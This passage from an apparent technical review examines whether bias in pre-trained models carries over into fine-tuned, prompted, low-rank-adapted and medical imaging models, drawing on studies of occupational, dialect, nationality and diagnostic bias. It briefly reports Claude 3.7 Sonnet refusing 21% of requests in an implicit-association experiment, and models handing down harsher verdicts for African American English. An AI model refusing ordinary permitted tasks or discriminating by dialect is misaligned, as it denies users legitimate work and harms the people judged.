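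The bias in the pre-trained model must have come from pre-training. RoBERTa's pre-training data presumably included web text that used "gay" as an insult, and after fine-tuning the model flagged a text containing only that word as toxic. The span argument would lead us to expect this when the target data contain no information about a cue. In the slides for their conference talk, Steed and colleagues accept that a pre-trained model "does confer some prejudice".

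The 0.93 for biographies without pre-training doesn't contradict this. Both RoBERTa's pre-training text and the biographies associate surgeons with men, and either could teach the model that link. Without pre-training, the model still learns it from the biographies. The experiment shows that pre-training isn't necessary for the bias, but not whether pre-training would contribute to it if the biographies were unbiased. Testing that requires removing the bias from the target data first, and deleting the identity terms came much closer to doing that.

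Part of the contrast between 0.93 for the pre-trained model and 0.09 for the model without pre-training is unsurprising, so the 0.93 is the more informative number. A model that starts from random weights and never sees the word "gay" has an arbitrary vector for it, so there is no reason to expect its errors to match the original pattern. The model without pre-training was also a poor classifier, with 67.4% accuracy on the toxicity task, compared with 94.3% for ordinary RoBERTa.

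Steed and colleagues tested SentDebias only on biographies, where the model could relearn the bias from the fine-tuning data. They did not try debiasing RoBERTa and then fine-tuning it on comments without the identity terms. Their conclusion that debiasing a pre-trained model is "mostly futile" may therefore not hold for a developer whose data never mention the affected group. They also cite *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) as evidence that a separate debiasing stage before fine-tuning can help.

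Deleting these comments, like deleting the photographs with rulers, removes evidence that could correct the pre-trained model. Keeping a few does not guarantee fairness either, because even a small number of mentions was enough for the model without pre-training to develop the same biases as the pre-trained one.

### Whether the two kinds of measure capture the same thing

Steed and colleagues' conclusions also depend on how they measured intrinsic bias. If a test measures little of what matters in the target task, a developer can improve the score without making the adapted model any fairer, even if bias does transfer.

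Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the most common test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues had introduced. For each word w, it computes

s(w) = mean similarity to the words in A − mean similarity to the words in B

where A might be career words and B family words. It then compares the scores of male words with those of female words. A large difference means that the vectors link men with careers and women with family.

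The researchers trained word vectors with two older methods, word2vec and fastText, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. They made some vectors more biased and others less biased, froze them, and trained hundreds of models on top. The models either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English and Spanish. If WEAT, a measure of bias in word vectors, were a good guide to task bias, WEAT scores and task bias should have risen and fallen together in every setting.

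Bias in the word vectors correlated moderately with bias in the pronoun task for word2vec, but not for fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. The correlation with the gap in true-positive rates was positive for one way of altering the vectors and negative for the other. In Spanish, the only positive correlation was for bias against migrants in one narrow setting, and the researchers thought it was probably noise. The choice of embedding method could even reverse the bias. Before any alteration, the English fastText models were 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while the word2vec models were 4 points less precise.

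A later re-analysis suggests that mismatched word lists caused part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using WEAT word lists drawn from the task itself. The correlations for the pronoun task were then moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. Even when the vectors had a WEAT score of zero, meaning no measured bias, the pronoun task still showed a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

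Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided debiasing methods that subtract a gender direction. Such methods leave words with similar stereotypes close together, so they can improve the WEAT score without affecting the task. SentDebias also works by subtraction, which may be another reason it had so little effect on the biographies task.

The results are no clearer for newer models, whose word vectors depend on the sentence. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 pre-trained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022). They measured how unevenly each model treated groups defined by gender, race or religion, both on intrinsic tests and on tasks. Few of the correlations between the two sets of scores were significantly positive, and some of those for religion were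 negative.

Matching the intrinsic measure to the task measure raised the correlation between them, though not always by much. One intrinsic test measured how groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the task measured toxicity. For gender, switching to toxic and non-toxic words raised the test's correlation with toxicity in generated text from 0.21 to 0.91, but raised its correlation with bias in a toxicity classifier only from −0.12 to 0.04.

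The task measures were unreliable too. Raising the randomness setting for GPT-2's output increased the share of sentences that a classifier scored as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%. Unreliable measures make a real relationship look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 to 1. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. Cao and colleagues could use only 12 of their models for text generation. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so their study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

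Other researchers found that whether intrinsic bias predicts task bias depends on which intrinsic test they use and what text they run it on. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on the biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with task bias, while CrowS-Pairs, a popular test built from pairs of sentences, correlated less. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated Orgad and colleagues' comparison but took the intrinsic measure on a different dataset from the task, and the measure then explained only 2.5% of the variation in task bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a growing tendency to treat bias as a family of context-dependent measurements.

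These studies also correlate different things. Steed and colleagues' correlation of 0.43 is across occupations within one model, so it concerns which groups the model will treat worst. Cao and colleagues compare models, which is more relevant to a developer choosing between them. A test could be good at identifying the groups a model will treat worst but useless for choosing between models. Neither correlation can settle whether bias transfers, because shared stereotypes can produce a correlation without transfer, and a poor test can miss transfer that does occur. Experiments that change the pre-trained model and keep the target data fixed provide better evidence.

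### Invented nationalities and political leanings

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that intrinsic bias closely matched the errors a fine-tuned model made when summarising text. They took short Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. In one example, a French sprinter became "Naoki Tsukahara", but the text still described an athlete from France. BART, a language model fine-tuned to summarise news, wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan".

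The researchers also asked the pre-trained model to complete sentences such as "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___". They counted how often it named the country associated with the name, then compared this with how often summaries invented that nationality. They grouped the results by the region of the new name:

| | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained BART links the name to the country | 14.3% | 54.5% | 71.2% | 35.3% |
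| Invented nationality, full fine-tuning | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| Invented nationality, small added layers | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| Invented nationality, last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% |

Across countries, the correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both BART and a second model, PEGASUS. PEGASUS made far fewer of these errors because it mostly copied phrases from the article. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other news datasets, errors became rarer but the correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.94.

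Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the method of adaptation affects how often these errors occur but not which nationalities they affect most. The table broadly supports this, although the proportions change. Training only the last layer cut the rate for European names by 77% and for Asian names by 57%, so the relative gap widened. That model also copied longer passages from the articles, which probably explains some of the improvement. Copying can't explain why the model with small added layers also did better, since it copied less than the fully fine-tuned one.

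The high correlations make sense because both measures test the same link between a name and a country. But the researchers did not alter the pre-training, so the correlations are weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would provide. They also suggest a benign explanation for the high rates for Asian names. Several of the languages, such as Japanese and Korean, are associated with a single country, whereas Swahili is the national language of both Kenya and Tanzania.

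In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) varied the pre-training by training copies of RoBERTa further on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, after filtering out likely hate speech. They then fine-tuned every copy in the same way on the same data, so only the political text could explain systematic differences between them.

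The extra text changed the models' answers to a political questionnaire, usually only slightly. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from 10 (conservative) to −10 (liberal).

After fine-tuning, the copies were about equally good at detecting hate speech overall, with balanced accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8% on one version of the dataset. Their accuracy differed more depending on whom the hate speech targeted. The copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people and 86.2% on hate speech against white people, while the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0% and 86.9%, respectively. In a separate task, left-leaning copies were better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning media, and right-leaning copies were better at detecting it from left-leaning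 media.

Differences of one or two points are small, and the results for single groups have no margins of error. Some of those results also don't fit the pattern. For example, the right-leaning Reddit copy was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men. But the models still differed after identical fine-tuning on more than 76,000 examples for the hate-speech task. This supports the weak form of the hypothesis, though the differences are too small to give much support to the strong form.

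### Newer generative models

RoBERTa, released in 2019, was built to fill in missing words. Developers today more often adapt far larger models that write text. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on three of these models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, which have between 2 and 8 billion weights.

The researchers first reduced the models' gender bias by training each model to give "women" and "men" nearly equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune the original and debiased versions to predict a person's income, employment or credit risk from a short description that included the person's sex. They took no further steps against bias during fine-tuning.

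The debiased models had smaller gaps between men and women in 23 of 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three fairness measures). When the researchers froze the models and trained only a new classifier, their published results show smaller gaps in 24 of 27. This is evidence against the view that debiasing a pre-trained model has no effect after fine-tuning.

The size of the improvement is closer to what Steed and colleagues found. Debiasing cut the intrinsic gap by 85% to 93%, but it reduced the fine-tuned models' departure from equalized odds on the income and employment datasets by only 4% to 11%. For Llama on the income data, that departure fell from 0.300 to 0.280. Most of the task bias presumably came from the target data, in which sex and income are related.

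On the credit data, the same measure fell from 0.214 to 0.109 for Phi-3 but rose from 0.130 to 0.240 for Llama. This dataset is much smaller than the others, and the researchers averaged over only three splits of each dataset, so neither change is strong evidence on its own.

The older finding that bias comes mainly from the target data therefore seems to hold for newer models when those data already contain the bias. None of the newer work repeats Steed and colleagues' most revealing test, which removed all mentions of a group from the target data. The test is worth repeating because today's models have seen far more text about every group before fine-tuning begins. Some indirect evidence suggests that these models already have biases that their fine-tuned versions could inherit. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on the biographies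 without any fine-tuning and found that the model recognised occupations more often when the person's first name fitted the stereotype.

Intrinsic bias also survives the general training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports correlations above 0.98 between models' intrinsic biases before and after this training, although the biases shrank somewhat. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) finds that a correction computed for a pre-trained model also works on its instruction-tuned version, and concludes that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change these biases. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correction can still work on a bias that fine-tuning has partly changed.

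Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed one model, OLMo 3, through its training. Unusually, OLMo 3's developers publish the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter version prompts for stories about workers in 15 occupations, left the workers' gender unspecified, and checked which gender the model chose.

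Every stage made the model more likely to write about a woman. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 3.14 times as high after the last stage, which would raise a 50% chance to 70% and 76%, respectively. But the occupational stereotypes remained. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses were among the most likely.

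Simple counts in the fine-tuning data don't explain the increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and where the data mentioned the 15 occupations, most of the people were men, which suggests the model should have written about fewer women. Some of the change after the first stage may come from the prompts, because the pre-trained model continued the opening of a story, while the later versions were told to write one. But the odds still rose from one later version to the next, even though they all received the same kind of instruction.

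## Prompting, instruction tuning and low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning on the target data can change any weight that contributes to a bias. Prompting changes no weights, and low-rank adaptation changes them only in a few directions, so these methods have fewer ways to remove a bias.

If a model's weights associate nurses with women, prompting does not remove that association. A good prompt can lead the model to an answer that depends little on it, but the developer has to find such a prompt, and the association may still affect the next task.

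With low-rank adaptation, a layer computes (W₀ + BA)x instead of W₀x. If the layer has 12,288 inputs and A has 2 rows, A maps at least 12,286 independent input directions to zero. For inputs in those directions, the layer produces the same output as before adaptation.

A low rank is no obstacle to removing one simple bias, though. Suppose the layer's input contains a group marker along a single direction u, a vector of length 1. Setting A = uᵀ and B = −W₀u gives

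(W₀ + BA)x = W₀(x − (u · x)u)

which deletes the marker before the old weights act on it. This correction has rank 1, the lowest possible. But training will move towards it only if the target data penalise the use of the marker, and a stereotype that involves many directions would need a higher rank.

### The same test before and after prompting

Studies of fine-tuning often measured intrinsic bias with one test and task bias with another, which made weak correlations between the two hard to interpret. *Bias after Prompting*, a paper from Apple, used the same measure for both. It took 3,160 sentences from WinoBias, a test set whose sentences each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." Half the sentences have a male pronoun and half a female one. In half of all the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person.

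The researchers measured selection bias, which is the rate at which the model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male minus the rate when it is female. If a model picks the mechanic in 60% of cases with "he" and 38% with "she", its selection bias for that occupation is 22 percentage points. The researchers averaged the absolute values over 40 occupations so that opposite biases would not cancel out.

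They first measured the bias in ordinary text generation. Then they turned the sentences into multiple-choice questions, with "Unknown" as a third option, and asked each question either alone or after three solved examples. The correlations below measure how similar the pattern of bias across occupations is in the two settings.

| Model | Text generation | Three solved examples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
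| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 points | 25.7 points | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 points | 11.2 points | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 points | 27.1 points | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 points | 29.2 points | 0.98 |

The Apple team contrast these correlations with the weaker ones from fine-tuning and conclude that bias does transfer under prompting. The comparison is a little unfair to the older studies. With prompting, the same weights process the same sentences twice, so one would expect a high correlation unless the prompt had a strong effect. The results do rule out one explanation that complicated Steed and colleagues' experiments on the bias transfer hypothesis, which is that a model could relearn a stereotype from the target data. A prompt without examples contains no target data, so the pattern must come from the existing weights.

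The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. Without examples, Llama 3 70B's selection bias fell 55%, from 22.0 to 9.9 points, although the correlation was still 0.94. The gap in its accuracy on unambiguous sentences between answers that fitted a stereotype and answers that contradicted one shrank from 5.4 to 2.0 points. Some of the drop in selection bias may come from the "Unknown" option, which lets the model avoid choosing.

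Falcon's average selection bias changed little, from 29.5 to 28.2 points, but the average combines two opposite changes. The bias fell from 19.2 to 11.0 points on unambiguous sentences and rose from 39.7 to 45.4 on ambiguous ones. A developer whose task always has a clear right answer would see an improvement that is not visible in the average or in the correlation of 0.97.

The choice of solved examples also affects bias. The researchers gave 100 examples to Llama 3 8B, using the same occupations as the test. Selection bias was 30.6 points when the examples followed stereotypes and 20.6 when they contradicted them. When the researchers also chose more examples about the occupations where the model was most biased, selection bias fell to 15.1 points, less than half the level in text generation. The correlation was still 0.91.

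The evidence for other groups is weaker. The researchers used a different bias score to test Llama 3 8B on BBQ, a set of questions about pairs of people, such as one rich and one poor. Without solved examples, the correlations were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The figure for age is less informative because there were only two age classes, old and not old. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the bias has the same direction in both settings, however much its size changes. The researchers also reported only the categories with statistically significant correlations, which would tend to leave out those where bias transferred least.

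They looked briefly at why the pattern is so stable. Mistral has 1,024 attention heads, components that determine which other words the model draws on as it processes each word. Adding a prompt slightly changed how the three most active heads behaved and had a negligible effect on the rest. But when the researchers replaced the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their average values, selection bias in text generation fell from 34.1 to 27.0 points. Replacing 20 heads reduced it only to 31.0.

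### Prompts that ask for fairness

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be fair. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same team, tested prompts that asked for gender equality and prompts that asked for misogynistic answers. It reported only the most effective prompt of each kind. With three solved examples, Llama 3 8B's selection bias was 25.7 points with a neutral prompt, 23.2 with the fair one and 31.1 with the biased one. The correlation with text generation never dropped below 0.92 for any of the four models.

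The later paper compared more elaborate remedies. One replaces the gendered terms with neutral placeholders, asks the model about the neutral version, and then asks again with the original terms. Another puts a reversed stereotype in front of the question, for instance that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, or that most of them are. Here are the results without solved examples for the two larger models:

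| Prompt | Llama 3 70B, bias | Llama 3 70B, correlation | Falcon 40B, bias | Falcon 40B, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 9.9 | 0.94 | 28.2 | 0.97 |
| Request for fairness | 11.8 | 0.94 | 29.7 | 0.98 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 6.0 | 0.88 | 18.0 | 0.93 |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 18.1 | −0.74 | 12.3 | 0.58 |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 29.0 | −0.80 | 15.5 | 0.87 |

Asking for fairness made both models slightly more biased. The reversed stereotypes reduced Falcon's bias but greatly increased that of Llama 3 70B. With the "all" version, Llama's bias nearly tripled and its correlation became negative, meaning that it now tended to favour women for stereotypically male jobs and men for stereotypically female ones. Its accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype fell from 99.0% to 83.3%.

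The placeholders cut the size of the bias by more than a third in both models, although they look like a failure if judged by the correlation alone. Llama 3 70B lost no accuracy. Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences dropped from 92.8% to 77.1%, so some of its apparent fairness may come from worse answers.

Asking a model to explain which answer options relied on stereotypes, and then to answer, also had mixed effects. It lowered selection bias from a baseline of 12.7 points to 9.0 for Llama 3 70B, and from a baseline of 32.3 to 30.9 for Falcon.

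The Apple team suggest that stronger reasoning may make a model respond better to such prompts. Four models are too few to establish that, and the smaller Llama is a poor fit because it scores well below the 70B version on a standard reasoning test, yet the placeholders reduced its correlation further, to 0.69. The safer conclusion for a developer is that a prompt that works on one model needs to be retested on the next.

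### Instruction tuning and hidden associations

The assistants that developers prompt have usually been through instruction tuning, in which a company fine-tunes the pre-trained model on examples of instructions and good responses. Many have also been trained with human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. These stages change the model's weights, so they could in principle remove biases that prompting leaves in place.

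*Bias after Prompting* compares two models before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Text generation | Three solved examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pre-trained | 40.9 points | 23.5 points | 73.9% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 34.1 points | 29.2 points | 92.6% |
| Falcon, pre-trained | 30.9 points | 26.2 points | 87.5% |
| Falcon, instruction-tuned | 29.5 points | 27.1 points | 82.5% |

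Instruction tuning reduced bias in text generation by 17% for Mistral and 5% for Falcon. But the reduction did not carry over to prompts with solved examples, where the tuned versions were slightly more biased than the pre-trained ones. Lower accuracy in the pre-trained version might explain this for Mistral, because partly random answers depend less on the pronoun. It can't explain the Falcon result, because Falcon's tuned version was less accurate than the pre-trained one and still slightly more biased.

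In WinoBias, a pronoun makes gender explicit. Training a model to be careful with explicit mentions of a group might not affect how it responds to subtler cues. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with African American English. They gave 12 models social-media posts in that dialect and posts in standard American English, some of which were direct translations of the dialect posts. One post began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its translation began "I am so happy". The models had to predict what each writer was like without being told the writer's race. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly.

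Researchers measured the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. Each model's five strongest associations received a score from −2 to 2 for how favourable they were.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more positive, by 0.83, while the hidden ones changed by only 0.12, which is not statistically significant. With only nine prompts per model, the rough 95% interval for the hidden stereotypes is wide, from −0.3 to 0.55, so a moderate improvement is possible but one as large as 0.83 is unlikely. The two models also differ in ways other than human feedback, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

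The dialect affected decisions as well. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models together convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of the time for those who used standard English. Larger models were better at processing the dialect and had weaker open stereotypes, but stronger hidden stereotypes.

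Hofmann and colleagues suggest a cause that fits the earlier distinction between data that doesn't address a bias and data that contradicts it. Companies filter out openly racist text and train models not to produce it, so training provides plenty of evidence against open prejudice. But the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so training doesn't push the model to change how it treats them.

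Other researchers have adapted psychology's Implicit Association Test, which measures how much longer people take to sort words when the categories go against a stereotype. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes a version for language models, in which researchers asked a model to place names such as Julia and Ben next to words such as "home" and "work". Commercial models trained to avoid expressing bias still made more stereotypical pairings than counter-stereotypical ones, and these pairings correlated with biased decisions.

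Lee and Lai's own version is closer to the original. It uses reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in those steps instead of measuring time. The model might be told to sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the other way round, and then asked where "Steve" belongs. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

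All five models in the study also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the test at least partly measures how unusual an instruction is rather than prejudice. Its results also depend on safety training. In the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer tokens for counter-stereotypical pairings than for stereotypical ones. It refused 21% of all requests, and 84% of its refusals concerned stereotypical pairings, whereas 85% of o3-mini's refusals concerned counter-stereotypical ones. The same kind of safety mechanism can therefore work against a stereotype in one model and favour it in another.

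The human test is disputed too. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used...* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an analysis of more than 100,000 sessions, which suggests that people's scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. A similar score for a language model is therefore weak evidence of anything like human implicit bias, though the pairings may still be useful if they predict decisions.

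Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found biased associations in all ten of the newer assistants they tested. The associations were strongest for race and socio-economic status, and stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

It is less clear whether reasoning step by step helps. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction in bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, with large differences between models and between kinds of bias, so both results may be right for the models concerned. On WinoBias, the Apple team found that reasoning left Llama 3 8B's selection bias at 34.4 points, well above the 25.7 with three solved examples. (Their text describes reasoning as the fairer method,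 but their table shows the opposite.)

A biased association in a finished assistant may come partly from the company's instruction data, so finding one does not show how much comes from pre-training. For dialect prejudice, at least, later training can't be the only source, because Hofmann and colleagues also found it in older models trained without human feedback, such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

### Low-rank updates and full fine-tuning

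Besides preserving an old bias, low-rank adaptation might perform poorly on small groups if its restricted update fits the common cases first and has little capacity left for the rest.

In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning on two image models and two language models. The tasks included detecting hate speech and judging age or gender from faces. They found no consistent pattern of low-rank adaptation being less fair. On ViT-Base, the smaller image model, low-rank adaptation was less accurate than full fine-tuning for the worst-off group when judging age, and further from equalized odds when judging gender. Both differences disappeared with the stronger Swin-v2-Large.

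The rank of the update made little difference to fairness. In translation experiments with ranks from 1 to 4,096, fairness stayed about the same once the rank was high enough for good translations.

The translation task also shows that the target data can strongly affect a model even when the update is small. The models translated sentences from Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender, into English. After fine-tuning on balanced translations, they used male and female pronouns about equally often with either method. After fine-tuning on stereotypical translations, they became heavily biased. Mistral was about equally biased with both methods, while Llama 2 was less biased with low-rank adaptation. A restricted update may limit both how much new bias a model learns and how much old bias it loses.

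This is mildly reassuring for the clinic, whose target data include both skin tones. The groups tested in Ding and colleagues' classification tasks also generally appeared in training, because the test examples were a random fifth of the dataset. The study does not cover groups missing from the target data, where the span argument implies the most trouble. It also didn't compare more and less biased versions of the same pre-trained model, so it can't show how much inherited bias each method preserves.

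*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that when language models were fine-tuned to be less toxic, low ranks tended to leave more of the original toxicity in place. In classification tasks, low ranks also widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups.

The toxicity result does not really conflict with Ding and colleagues' findings, because removing an old behaviour requires a model to move away from its pre-trained state, and learning a new task may not. The classification results do conflict, possibly because Ding and colleagues made sure low-rank adaptation matched full fine-tuning in overall performance, which for some tasks took a higher rank. If a rank is too low for the task, performance may drop first for small groups. A developer who picks a rank by average accuracy alone could miss that drop.

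The way bias is measured can also create apparent differences between the methods. Ding and colleagues asked fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 yes-or-no questions about the gender of people who had written 50,000 restaurant and business reviews. The fully fine-tuned model answered "Yes" more than 99% of the time, and the low-rank one answered "No" 99% of the time. Each model still gave mostly the same answer when the question was reversed. The models differed only in which word they tended to output, so an auditor who asked only whether the reviewer was male would have wrongly concluded that the two methods produced opposite gender biases.

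Ding and colleagues had chosen these reviews because the writer's gender was hard to guess, and nobody had tried to debias the models. The fine-tuned models still tended to be less biased than the pre-trained ones when they had to guess the writer's gender. Fine-tuning on almost any text changes a model's answers, and some of those changes will look like debiasing.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that overlook the effect of fine-tuning itself on bias. To test whether cleaned data make a model fairer, some researchers compare a model fine-tuned on the cleaned data with the original pre-trained model. The right comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same data before cleaning. In an invented example, a pre-trained model has a bias score of 60, which falls to 54 after fine-tuning on the original text and to 53 after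 fine-tuning on the cleaned text. The first comparison attributes the whole 7-point drop to the cleaning, although 6 points came from fine-tuning itself and only 1 from the cleaning.

Görge and colleagues built a system that removes stereotypes from text and balances how often the text mentions each group by adding copies of sentences with the group terms swapped. This made the text less biased by their measures, but when they fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on it, the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. The benchmarks may partly explain this, since many use artificial sentences unlike the training text. Still, a developer can't assume that cleaner fine-tuning data have made a model fairer without measuring the difference.

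## Medical models built on pre-trained encoders

Labelled medical images are scarce because an expert has to examine each one and privacy rules limit how hospitals share them. Many developers therefore start with an encoder, which is a large pre-trained model without its final classifier. They keep the encoder frozen and train only a small classifier on its features.

Building on a pre-trained encoder can save a great deal of labelling. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, describe an encoder that Sellergren and colleagues built for chest X-rays. With only 45 labelled X-rays, a classifier on top of it detected tuberculosis with an AUC of 0.95. Sellergren's team had 528 X-rays for predicting COVID-19 patients' outcomes, and freezing the encoder worked better than fine-tuning all of it. *OphMAE* (2026) reports similar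 tests on eye scans, with as few as 100 labelled examples. But freezing an encoder also makes any bias inherited from it harder to correct.

### A frozen encoder for chest X-rays

Sellergren and colleagues pre-trained their encoder on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. Outside developers can submit an image and receive its features, but they can't fine-tune the encoder because they can't download its weights.

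Glocker and colleagues tested it on 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert, a public American dataset. The X-rays came from 23,623 male and 19,261 female patients, all recorded as Asian, Black or White. They trained three classifiers of increasing size on the frozen features and compared these with DenseNet-121, a conventional network pre-trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned on the same X-rays. They resampled the test set to correct for differences between groups in size, age and disease rates.

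The researchers first looked for the directions in which each model's features varied most. The first three directions mainly separated healthy from diseased patients. Along each one, they compared men with women and each racial group with the other two, which made 12 comparisons. Ten showed significant differences in the frozen encoder, compared with four in the conventional network. Men and women differed along all three directions in the encoder and along none in the conventional network.

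The researchers then set each model's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients, and scored each group by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. With the frozen encoder, the score for recognising an X-ray with no disease was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the model's average. The score for detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These are relative changes, so if the average were 0.60 (80% minus 20%), a group with an 11% drop would score about 0.53. The drops were similar for all three classifiers, so a larger classifier helped little. The conventional network was more accurate and had smaller gaps.

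Both networks were pre-trained, so the comparison does not test transfer learning against training from scratch. They differed in their pre-training data and in whether the researchers could fine-tune them, and either difference could have produced the larger gaps. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may partly explain them. They also suggest that the mostly Indian pre-training data may have contributed to the racial differences, but they could not trace the origin of the bias.

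### Missed diagnoses and disease rates

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a model that needs no labelled target data. It started from CLIP and learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. To make a diagnosis, it compares an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the closer match. The researchers tested it on five datasets, two of which record race. The table shows the number of images in the main groups.

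| Dataset | Women | Men | Black | White | Aged 18–40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (US) | 170,698 | 186,469 | 55,611 | 218,037 | 49,353 | 53,935 |
| CheXpert (US) | 90,833 | 132,625 | 11,999 | 125,990 | 30,808 | 35,924 |
| NIH (US) | 48,780 | 63,340 | – | – | 31,037 | 1,019 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 79,880 | 80,856 | – | – | 14,033 | 37,562 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 2,227 | 3,096 | – | – | 874 | 260 |

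On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or more accurate, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. On MIMIC, it classified sick patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. On PadChest, the gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the 18 to 40 and over-80 age groups exceeded 20 points for 45 of them. The largest gaps are based on few cases, with a sex gap of 24.1 points for a finding with 102 images and an age gap of 100 points for one with 163.

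In the groups where CheXzero missed disease more often, it also raised fewer false alarms. Differences in disease rates can produce this pattern even if a model estimates every patient's risk correctly. Suppose 20% of young patients and 70% of old patients are ill, and 30% of X-rays from both ill and healthy patients in each group are too ambiguous to help with diagnosis. The best risk estimate for a patient with an ambiguous X-ray is then the disease rate in their group, 20% or 70%. If the model flags patients whose risk is above 50%, it flags all the old patients with ambiguous X-rays and none of the young ones. It therefore misses 30% of ill young patients but no ill old patients, and wrongly flags 30% of healthy old patients but no healthy young patients.

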